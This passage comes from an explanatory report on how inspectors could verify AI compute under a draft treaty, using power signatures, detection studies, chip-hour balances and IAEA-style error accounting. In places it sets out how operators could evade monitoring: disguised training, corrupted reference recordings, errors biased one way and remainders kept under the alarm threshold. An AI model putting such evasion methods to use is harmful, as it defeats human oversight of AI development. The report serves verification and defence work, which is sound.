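An energy total can match the declaration even if the chips spent some of their time on a second job. A power trace, which records the power draw at short intervals, may reveal that job because different programs make a chip's power rise and fall in different patterns, called power signatures.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, exchange results over the network and adjust the parameters. They draw more power while calculating than while waiting for each other. In a large run all the chips go through these steps together, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

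*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In each step, the forward pass caused a short burst of high power and the backward pass a longer, more uneven stretch. Some runs repeated both passes several times before adjusting the parameters. As in Ai2's measurements, power dropped whenever the software saved a checkpoint.

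Larger models, batches and sequences raised the power only until the chip neared its limit. After that, they mainly made each step longer. On busy chips, step timing may therefore identify a run better than power level. Steps were also shorter and more regular on the H100 and H200 than on older chips.

Step times could explain the protein model's 20,000 chip-hours. A slow run, with steps of 1.13 seconds, would produce about 0.9 cycles per second for all 13 days. A fast run, with steps of 0.71 seconds, would produce 1.4 cycles per second for a little over eight days, followed by nearly five days of something else. The inspector would measure these times with a meter instead of relying on the operator's log.

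Running a finished model for users, called inference, usually has no such steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

### Recognising training, or matching a declared job

Power signatures were a tool for supervising scientific computers before anyone proposed them for AI agreements. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) measured the current drawn by a rack of machines and used machine learning to build a "fingerprint" of each program. If the current matched no known program, administrators would get an alert and examine the code.

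Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use signatures in an AI agreement. An inspector can train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, or record the permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flag anything that departs from the recordings. The second method needs no examples of prohibited work. It is also harder to fool, because a hidden job must resemble the declared work rather than merely look unlike training.

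Baker and colleagues would count chip-hours as explained only if their signature matches a verified job. They would get the expected signature by running the job on similar hardware that the inspector trusts, or by modelling it. Signatures could also help check the reference utilization, because the trace might look different from the expected one if an operator trained with faster software than the inspector assumed. But Baker and colleagues don't know whether an operator could produce the same signature with fewer chip-hours, which would defeat the method.

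In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Four studies published between June and November 2026 reported detection rates.

### What the four studies measured

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier judged whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Like any method that uses on-chip readings, theirs depends on the operator not falsifying them. They also compared the chip's readings with a plug-in power meter on one desktop computer. During some disguised runs, the meter picked up extra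 processor activity that the chip's readings missed.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by placing a coil around the power cables of a single H200. They took 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings per second. The traces covered 17 language models, during inference and training, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Parameter updates were the clearest sign of training, because they move a lot of data with little arithmetic, which makes the power dip. Such fast sampling may be unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings.

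In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson tested the signature check on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was inference with a small language model, plus idle time. Kimpson's monitor, fitted to that work alone, scored each five-second window by how unusual it was and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored too high. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. Half an hour of inference is too short to rule out several false alarms per hour of such work.

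Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole site would be enough to detect training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one from published descriptions of training and their own model of inference. Their software searches for a frequency at which the power repeatedly rises and falls, and tracks that frequency as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

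The meter must take at least two readings a second, or about 3.4 if it filters out faster changes. Each reading must average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a meter that is good enough for an energy total may be too slow to detect a second job. Some sites may also install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid. The meter then has to sit between that equipment and the chips.

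All four studies also tested disguised training, and some disguises lowered detection considerably:

| Study | Main result | Lowest rates under disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87%, for disguises based on knowledge of the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
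| Kimpson | All 188 episodes | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others. Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that worked best in the two classifier studies, and none of the disguises adapted to the monitor.

Disguises also slow the hidden job. Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of 28% to 69% of training speed, so a disguised job would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, making it easier to find in the chip-hour accounts. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, training a model equally well took 93% more compute with the disguise that worked best against the site meter.

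### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check is only as good as its recordings of declared work, and Kimpson's monitor uses two. The pattern recording defines what normal work looks like. The threshold recording sets the alarm level, so that only 5% of its windows score higher. Kimpson introduced faults into both to see what would happen:

| Fault | Hidden training | Declared work | Known training job |
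|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time missing from both recordings | Detected | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Not needed to find the fault |
| Idle time missing from the pattern recording only | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | 0.17% of windows flagged |
| 90 seconds of training in the threshold recording | Hardest job to detect missed completely | No extra alarms | At least 99.66% flagged |
| Four minutes of training in the pattern recording | Another fine-tuning run missed completely | No extra alarms | Flagged only if it is a different kind of training |

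If a kind of declared work is missing from both recordings, it sets off constant alarms, so the inspector can tell that something is wrong. The other faults give no warning. Work that appears only in the threshold recording gets a high score, which raises the alarm level above the scores of hidden training. Training in the threshold recording has the same effect, while training in the pattern recording makes other training look normal.

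An inspector can check for these silent faults by running a known training job on the chip and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. A working monitor flagged every window of such a job, so the 0.17% in the table reveals the missing idle time. The same job would not reveal the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recording, because ordinary training still scores above the raised alarm level. The test job therefore has to resemble the hidden work the inspector is worried about.

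The inspector should also be present for the recordings and spread them over several days. When Kimpson used about four minutes of one day's inference as the reference, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that day's run.

An exempt training run would need more recordings than this, because its chips also evaluate checkpoints, restart after crashes and run trials. If the reference covered any of these badly, the monitor could raise constant alarms or miss a second job.

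### Hidden training beside declared training

Any training is a violation at a site that may only run inference, but at an exempt site the declared work is itself training. A classifier that correctly labels the work there as training all day therefore gives the inspector no evidence about a second job. None of the four studies tests whether a monitor can pick out a hidden training run beside a declared one.

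Rahman and Tajdari mixed disguised training with inference and with programs unrelated to AI, but not with other training. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised traces contains a single workload, and their disguises aimed to make training look like inference. Their classifier worked on unfamiliar models because training has similar features across models, but an inspector looking for a second training job would need features that differ between training runs.

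Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site runs permitted training as well as inference, with four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, each with 1.25% of the peak power. They set the alarm level so that these jobs would rarely trigger it. That would be a serious weakness at an exempt site. A hidden job of 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, would use about 1% as much compute as an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and probably about 1% as much power, so it would tend not to trigger the alarm.

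In another test, they reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20% and gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The software raised an alarm every time. But the smaller jobs have their own rhythms, which may have contributed to the alarms, so the result doesn't show that the software could single out an undeclared run. The software also follows only the strongest rhythm, which would normally come from the declared run at an exempt site.

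Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also find permitted training, and that working out which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is would require the energy total. As the previous section explained, an energy total puts only a weak limit on how much work could be hidden.

The most direct evidence comes from the last fault in Kimpson's table. When training made up 7% of the pattern recording, the monitor accepted every window of a separate full fine-tuning run as declared work. It still flagged every window of a lighter kind of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters. A monitor with recordings of declared training might therefore miss a hidden run of the same kind as the declared training, even if it catches other kinds.

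This is weak evidence about an exempt site. All the runs used the same 168-million-parameter language model on the same chip, so the two full fine-tuning runs were probably much more alike than runs of a protein model and a chatbot would be. The monitor also used features that Gargiulo and Kulp chose to separate training from inference. Features chosen to separate two training runs might do better, but nobody has published such a test.

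### What the declared run's signature would have to show

The inspector could record the declared run's signature during the timed test of the operator's code before the main run, or later during re-execution. For the protein model, the trace of the main run would then have to match in several ways:

- **Step length:** each cycle should last about 0.71 seconds, as it did in the test.
- **Number of steps:** the trace should contain about a million cycles, or 200,000 per epoch. If the operator declared eight epochs but ran five, 600,000 cycles would be missing, unless another job had filled the gap with similar ones.
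- **Checkpoints:** with ten checkpoints per epoch, power should drop briefly about every four hours.
- **Synchronization:** all 64 chips should speed up and slow down together, because each step waits for the slowest chip. A server with a different rhythm is probably running something else.
- **Remainder:** once the inspector has subtracted the declared pattern, no second rhythm should be left.

The last of these is the hardest to check from a site meter. Random variation in step time blurs each rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues' software divides frequencies into bands 0.06 cycles per second wide. A second job with steps of about 0.68 to 0.74 seconds could therefore blend into the protein model's rhythm. A meter on each server would help if the hidden job ran on its own machines, but not if it shared chips with the declared run.

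Honestly declared runs also vary in speed. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which overheated chips or congested networks slowed training by tens of percent, for anywhere from less than a minute to hours. The inspector has to allow for such slowdowns, and a developer could use that allowance to hide other work. If steps may take 10% longer than in the test, a developer could hide about 10²³ FLOP in an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilization, which is the draft treaty's limit for further training.

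Some scientific models don't have a constant step length. GraphCast's forecast chains grew longer near the end of training, so its expected signature would have to change with the declared schedule. A site meter could also easily miss a small model's training job. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%.

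A scientific site may also run simulations whose power use has a regular rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, five kinds of work that didn't train a model, including a repeating program unrelated to AI, looked like training in at least 97% of traces. An unexpected rhythm is therefore a reason to ask for the job log, but it doesn't prove a violation.

A matching signature doesn't prove compliance either. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that discarded every parameter update just as it flagged real training, so the trace shows the schedule of the work but not whether a model learned anything. The inspector still needs checkpoints and re-execution to confirm that those steps produced the declared model.

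To measure how well these methods work, researchers could record a declared training run alone, then add a second training job at several sizes, with step lengths both similar to and different from the declared run's. They could then report the smallest job that the monitor detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues' dataset could help them choose features that distinguish one run from another, but it covers only language models, so they would need new recordings for protein and weather models.

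## Drawing up the balance and judging what is left over

After checking the logs, the energy total and the power trace, the inspector finishes by subtracting the chip-hours that supported declarations explain from the metered chip-hours. An example with a larger protein model than the earlier one shows how much the result depends on the inspector's judgement.

The operator declares 10 billion parameters, a dataset of a trillion tokens and two epochs. By the 6ND rule, this implies 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. On chips with a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, the run takes 84,260 chip-hours at the operator's utilization figure of 40%, or 67,408 at 50%. The meters recorded 150,000 chip-hours, and the operator attributes 40,000 of them to failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps.

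| | 40% accepted | 50% was achievable | 50% was achievable, sweeps unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered chip-hours | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Final run | 84,260 | 67,408 | 67,408 |
| Failed runs and sweeps | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Unexplained chip-hours | 25,740 | 42,592 | 82,592 |
| Operations they could supply | 4.6 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| The same at 100 times the scale | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

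The last two rows assume that a hidden job would reach 50% utilization even if the declared run reached only 40%, since the hidden job's software may be better. The bottom row could describe a model with 100 billion parameters trained on two passes over 10 trillion tokens. Training it would take more than five times the compute used for Evo 2, the largest biology model mentioned earlier.

The meter reading is the same in all three columns. The remainders differ because of two judgements, about achievable utilization and about whether the sweeps took place. The inspector should time a rerun of some training segments and sample the trials before treating any remainder as a finding.

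The smallest remainder, 25,740 chip-hours, is weak evidence of a second job. An honest team could easily have failed to log that many chip-hours of trials. The declared development compute is about half that of the final run, whereas Ai2 used more than twice as much compute for Olmo 3's pre-training experiments as for pre-training itself. But the same chip-hours could supply more than four times the compute at which monitoring of a run starts under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The balance also misses any second job that shared chips with the declared run, and the energy total puts only a loose limit on the size of such jobs.

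### How errors combine

Suppose the reruns and samples support the operator's figures, and the inspector estimates a standard error, or typical size of error, for each entry: 1% for the metered total, 5% for the final run and 10% for development. In chip-hours, these are 1,500, 4,213 and 4,000. If the errors are independent, they will often point in different directions and partly cancel. The standard error of the remainder is then

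√(1,500² + 4,213² + 4,000²) = 6,000 chip-hours

If all three errors pushed the remainder the same way, they would add up to 9,713.

Errors cancel more completely when a total has many independent parts. If the operator ran 100 trials of 400 chip-hours each, and each log entry is off by 10% in a random direction, the total is off by about 400 chip-hours. If every entry is 10% too high, the total is too high by 4,000 chip-hours.

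The International Atomic Energy Agency's statistical manual for nuclear inspectors (IAEA, 1982) treats random, systematic and short-term systematic errors separately. The power sensors described earlier can have all three. Gaps in sampling cause mostly random errors, a sensor that always reads high causes a systematic error, and an error that lasts from one driver update to the next is a short-term systematic one. The utilization figure is a source of systematic error because the inspector applies one number to the whole run.

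A dishonest operator can make all its errors in the same direction. If the inspector can't refute a final-run figure that is 5% too high or a development figure that is 10% too high, the operator can hide 8,213 chip-hours and present a balance with nothing left over.

The inspector must also decide how large a remainder should trigger an alarm. The IAEA plans nuclear accounts using a false-alarm probability below 5% and a detection probability of 90–95% (*IAEA Safeguards*, 1985). If errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm level at 1.645 standard errors, or 9,870 chip-hours in this example. A hidden job must be twice that size, 19,740 chip-hours or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, for the alarm to catch it 95% of the time. Even the smallest remainder in the table is far above the alarm level, so the inspector would have to follow it up even after accepting every entry.

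If the meters are accurate, an operator who knows the alarm level could hide about 18,000 chip-hours, or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, by combining 8,213 chip-hours of inflated entries with a remainder just under that level.

### A fixed quantity in a growing flow

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a plant's records of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, looking for a shortfall large enough to matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The threshold is the same at every plant because it is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, but measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles.

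The IAEA distinguishes between item facilities and bulk facilities. At an item facility, the material stays in units that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, and the accounts alone should be enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity. At a bulk facility, the material is a liquid, powder or gas that must be measured. The detection goal there depends partly on the amount handled and the measurement uncertainty, although for most bulk facilities the agency could still aim for one significant quantity or less in 1985.

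At reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, measurement error can be too large to meet the goal. The IAEA describes a plant designed to process 200 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel is 1% plutonium and the annual balance has a standard error of 1%, that error is 20 kilograms of plutonium. A theft would have to reach about 66 kilograms, or eight significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of causing an alarm. At a plant a tenth of the size with the same percentage error, 6.6 kilograms would be enough.

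Chips resemble fuel assemblies because the inspector can count them and seal the racks. Their operations are more like the plutonium dissolved in a tank, since the inspector has to estimate them. If percentage errors stay the same, the run at 100 times the scale has a standard error of 600,000 chip-hours, and most hidden jobs disappear into it:

| Hidden job | Chance of an alarm, 150,000 metered chip-hours | Chance of an alarm, 15 million |
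|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 24% | 5% |
| 10²³ FLOP | Almost 100% | 6% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Too large to fit | 24% |

The inspector would get a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no hidden job. For the larger run, the inspector might be able to detect a smaller hidden job than the table suggests if the run consisted of 100 parts with independent errors. The standard error would then be 60,000 chip-hours, and the smallest job with a 95% chance of detection would be 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10²⁴. That is still ten times the figure for the smaller run.

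Drawing up the balance more often helps detect a hidden job that the operator runs all at once. At plants that make fuel from plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA plans two to four full inventories a year, with other inspections once or twice a month. An inspector could likewise split 15 million chip-hours into 100 balances of 150,000 each. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 balances would produce about five false alarms. The operator could also spread a job of 10²⁴ FLOP evenly, so that only 10²² FLOP fell within each balance.

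The inspector can counter this by adding up the remainders from successive periods. A hidden job that takes 10²² FLOP per period has a 24% chance of causing an alarm in any one balance, but about a 94% chance when 12 remainders are added together, because the hidden work grows twelvefold while independent random errors grow only about 3.5-fold. But systematic errors grow as fast as the hidden work. If the inspector overestimated an honest laboratory's utilization by the same amount every month, it would look just like a laboratory that was steadily diverting a small amount of compute.

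Random checks scale better than totals do. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording digital fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later ask for the originals. They calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were.

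A hidden job of fixed size still becomes a smaller share of a larger total. In the example, 10²² FLOP is 3.7% of the metered chip-hours. If the operator covers the job with false log entries that all fail when rerun, 79 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the total were 100 times larger, the inspector would need about 8,000 draws. That is a lot of re-execution, but each extra draw improves the chance of detection, whereas recalculating a biased total does not.

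Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that they can look for missing plutonium, which still exists somewhere. Chip-hours are gone once used, and the trained model they produced may fit on a portable drive.

### Published tolerances

Several published margins of error were developed for purposes other than this one. The table shows how much compute each would leave unexamined if applied to the example run and to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

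| Tolerance | Purpose | Beside 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Beside 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, Dean and Larsen | Pacing the industry as a whole | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²² |
| 30%, European Commission | Estimating training compute under the AI Act | 3.6 × 10²² | 3 × 10²³ |
| Factor of 2, Erben and colleagues | Largest usual gap between two honest estimates | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Tenfold, Erben and colleagues | Gap that counts as evidence of a violation | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

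The European Commission allows an error of 30% because developers may have to estimate a model's compute before training is complete. It expects them to document their assumptions. When a rule depends on whether a model is above or below a threshold, an error of this size matters only for models near it.

The Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. On a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the permitted margin of error is three times that compute threshold. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the criterion is a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The permitted error on that model's compute would be enough to train a language model that meets the criterion.

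Erben and colleagues' tenfold threshold would not flag any remainder in the example. At 50% utilization, 150,000 chip-hours amount to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 2.2 times the declared run. The meters would have to record about 674,000 chip-hours to reach the threshold.

Percentages also work poorly in a balance because the remainder is a fairly small difference between large numbers. If the true utilization was 44% instead of 40%, the final run took 7,660 fewer chip-hours, which reduces the entry for the run by 9% but increases the smallest remainder by 30%.

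A better tolerance would be a fixed number of operations, based on what a hidden job could do with them, just as a significant quantity of plutonium is based on what somebody could do with it. Under the draft treaty, the obvious choice is 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts. That would be 8% of the example run, 1% of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and less than 0.1% of the run 100 times as large as the example. No balance described so far is precise enough to meet the last figure, so at a site that large the inspector would need to rely mainly on other checks.

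### What the remainder could train

The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium was the same in 2022 as in 1985. An equivalent figure for compute would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines estimate the compute used to train eight widely used models, most of them language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The smallest remainder, 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, is about 60% of what the language model with 3.8 billion parameters needed. The middle remainder would have been just enough to train that model, and the largest would have been enough for another with 2.6 billion parameters. Language models can also take less compute than any of these. An earlier draft of the guidelines listed several trained with under 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission later set those models aside as unrepresentative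 because non-commercial groups had trained them for research.

By late 2026, the same compute should achieve more. If the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite has continued since July 2025, a developer could now do with 4.6 × 10²² FLOP what took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP at that date. The rate is uncertain. Erben and colleagues note that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and that testing efficiency at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive.

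A model trained from scratch with any of the three remainders would probably be far behind the frontier, since DeepSeek-V3 needed over 20 times as much compute as the largest of them. Further training of an existing model is the more serious possibility, because even the smallest remainder is more than 120 times the compute that EngGPT2's developers reported for post-training. However, only the largest remainder exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training.

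Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep improving old models with post-training that adds little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but warn that it would make compute thresholds ineffective. Such post-training would also weaken this balance, because a remainder small enough to ignore could then produce a large gain in ability.

At 100 times the scale, every remainder exceeds the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The smallest is 2.57 million chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. The largest passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

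Hiding the job from a power monitor could reduce how much training the remainder allows. Kimpson and colleagues put the extra compute for their most effective disguise at 93% to 267%, so an operator who needed it would get only 1.3 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP of ordinary training from the smallest remainder.

### Limits on the links between chips

A remainder is most dangerous if one job can use all of it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the adjustments each chip has calculated for the parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes, whereas text takes only a few bytes per token.

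Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for the text that a finished model reads and writes. At one megabyte per second, a 20-gigabyte exchange would take 5.6 hours. They think data centres could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but not the operator's code. Baker and colleagues similarly mention locking chips into "fixed sets" that are impractical for training, so that inspectors who care only about AI development can focus on the other chips.

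Like the separate trial cluster described earlier, the limit suits chips used for trials and evaluations, not those that train a large exempt model. Suppose both versions of the example last 49 days, the smaller on 128 chips and the larger on 12,800. The smaller run fits in one group, so the limit makes no difference. In the larger run, if all the chips were linked, the 4 million development chip-hours could give one hidden job 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% utilization. If the chips were divided into groups of 128, no group could exceed 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

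That is about a 26-fold reduction, but it still leaves each group enough compute to exceed the draft's limit for further training. To keep each group below 10²³ FLOP over the 49 days, the inspector would have to limit it to 47 chips. A limit of 10²² FLOP would allow only four chips per group, and many honest trials need more than that.

Slow links also don't prevent every kind of cooperation. Scher and Thiergart's main caveat is that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run together. Developers can train copies of a model separately and merge their parameters, and the Commission's guidelines count the compute of all the merged parts. An operator could also pass a job from one group to the next. A checkpoint for the 10-billion-parameter model would be about 120 gigabytes, which a link running at one megabyte per second could carry in 33 hours.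 The inspector therefore needs to measure how much data crosses each link, as well as limit the link's speed.

### Whether totals are too coarse

Critics can argue that a total contains too little information to expose a determined operator. The operation count is the same for proteins and for English text, and a state trying to cheat would keep its second job within the margin the inspector allowed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error, especially when inspectors rely on external sensors.

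Their methods are also meant for larger violations. They define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 50% utilization would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 500 times the amount at which monitoring starts under the draft treaty. An inspector who used the same methods to enforce the treaty's threshold would be applying them far below the scale they were meant for.

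The objection is convincing against a balance used alone, but weaker against one combined with re-execution, because each check makes the other harder to defeat. An operator who forges a training record needs compute to create checkpoints that will pass a rerun. Compute accounting limits how much spare compute the operator has for this, so Baker and colleagues list it among the defences against forgery. Re-execution, in turn, tests the declarations that the balance depends on.

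Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and external sensors combined with reruns. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The balance is part of the sensor layer. If it has a 24% chance of exposing a job of 10²² FLOP, and two other layers each have an independent 50% chance, the three together would expose the job 81% of the time.

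These layers may be less independent when the job is small. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees who might report a violation, but a few loyal people could probably use 25,740 chip-hours without anyone else knowing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would then fail together. The technical layers aren't ready yet, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent them until research makes substantial progress.

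Two newer proposals would monitor the site's boundaries. One, from Cankaya and colleagues, uses network devices meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a hidden training run out secretly over the network. The devices wouldn't prevent the run itself, and inspectors would still have to stop anyone from taking a storage drive off the site. The current design is for sites that serve language models to customers, so it would need adapting for a scientific laboratory.

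*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes using a country's electricity accounts to find undeclared data centres. Combined with meters inside declared sites, the same accounts might also limit how much power an operator could divert to hidden chips at those sites. The paper leaves that combination for future work.

### Graded responses to a discrepancy

In nuclear inspections, most anomalies have innocent causes, such as mistakes in records or measurements. The IAEA investigates each one, which brings the final false-alarm rate far below the 5% used for planning. An inspector of AI chips should also expect most anomalies to have innocent causes. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become more severe only if the ambiguity remains.

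The mildest response is to request clarification. Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts from both sides to handle such requests, so that a question doesn't immediately become an accusation. To account for the remaining 25,740 chip-hours, the inspector could ask for missing logs of trials, evaluations and restarts. The inspector should rerun a larger share of any entries filed late than of those filed before the work began.

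If the answers don't account for the gap, the inspector can open a focused investigation. This could mean rerunning more training segments, sampling more trials, metering particular racks separately or interviewing more staff. In the example, the inspector would also test at this stage whether 50% utilization was achievable, because if it was, the remainder would rise to 42,592 chip-hours. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an ambiguous finding by measuring a plant's whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent here would be to stop all jobs, recount the chips and check every meter before restarting.

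More intrusive checks put the operator's secrets at risk. An automated test might normally report only whether a declaration passed, but the two sides could agree to let it release more detail. People could then examine the declarations directly, starting with employees who already know the work. As a last resort, the inspector could read the code.

In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation in progress but couldn't undo finished training. A pause would be hard to justify over 25,740 chip-hours that might be forgotten trials. At 100 times the scale, even the smallest remainder could supply more than four times the draft treaty's ceiling, so a short pause would be easier to defend.

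An operator might also try to build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to deter this. One simple version would deduct unexplained chip-hours from the operator's next allowance. Honest laboratories with poor records would lose some compute, but nobody would have to prove that an operator had cheated.

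In the nuclear system, if a suspicion of non-compliance remains after these steps, the IAEA's director general takes it to the agency's Board of Governors. If the board agrees there is a case to answer, it informs the member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The same procedure applies if inspectors cannot verify that no material is missing, so a state gains nothing by making its records impossible to check. The draft treaty's rule that unverifiable chips must be switched off has the same effect.
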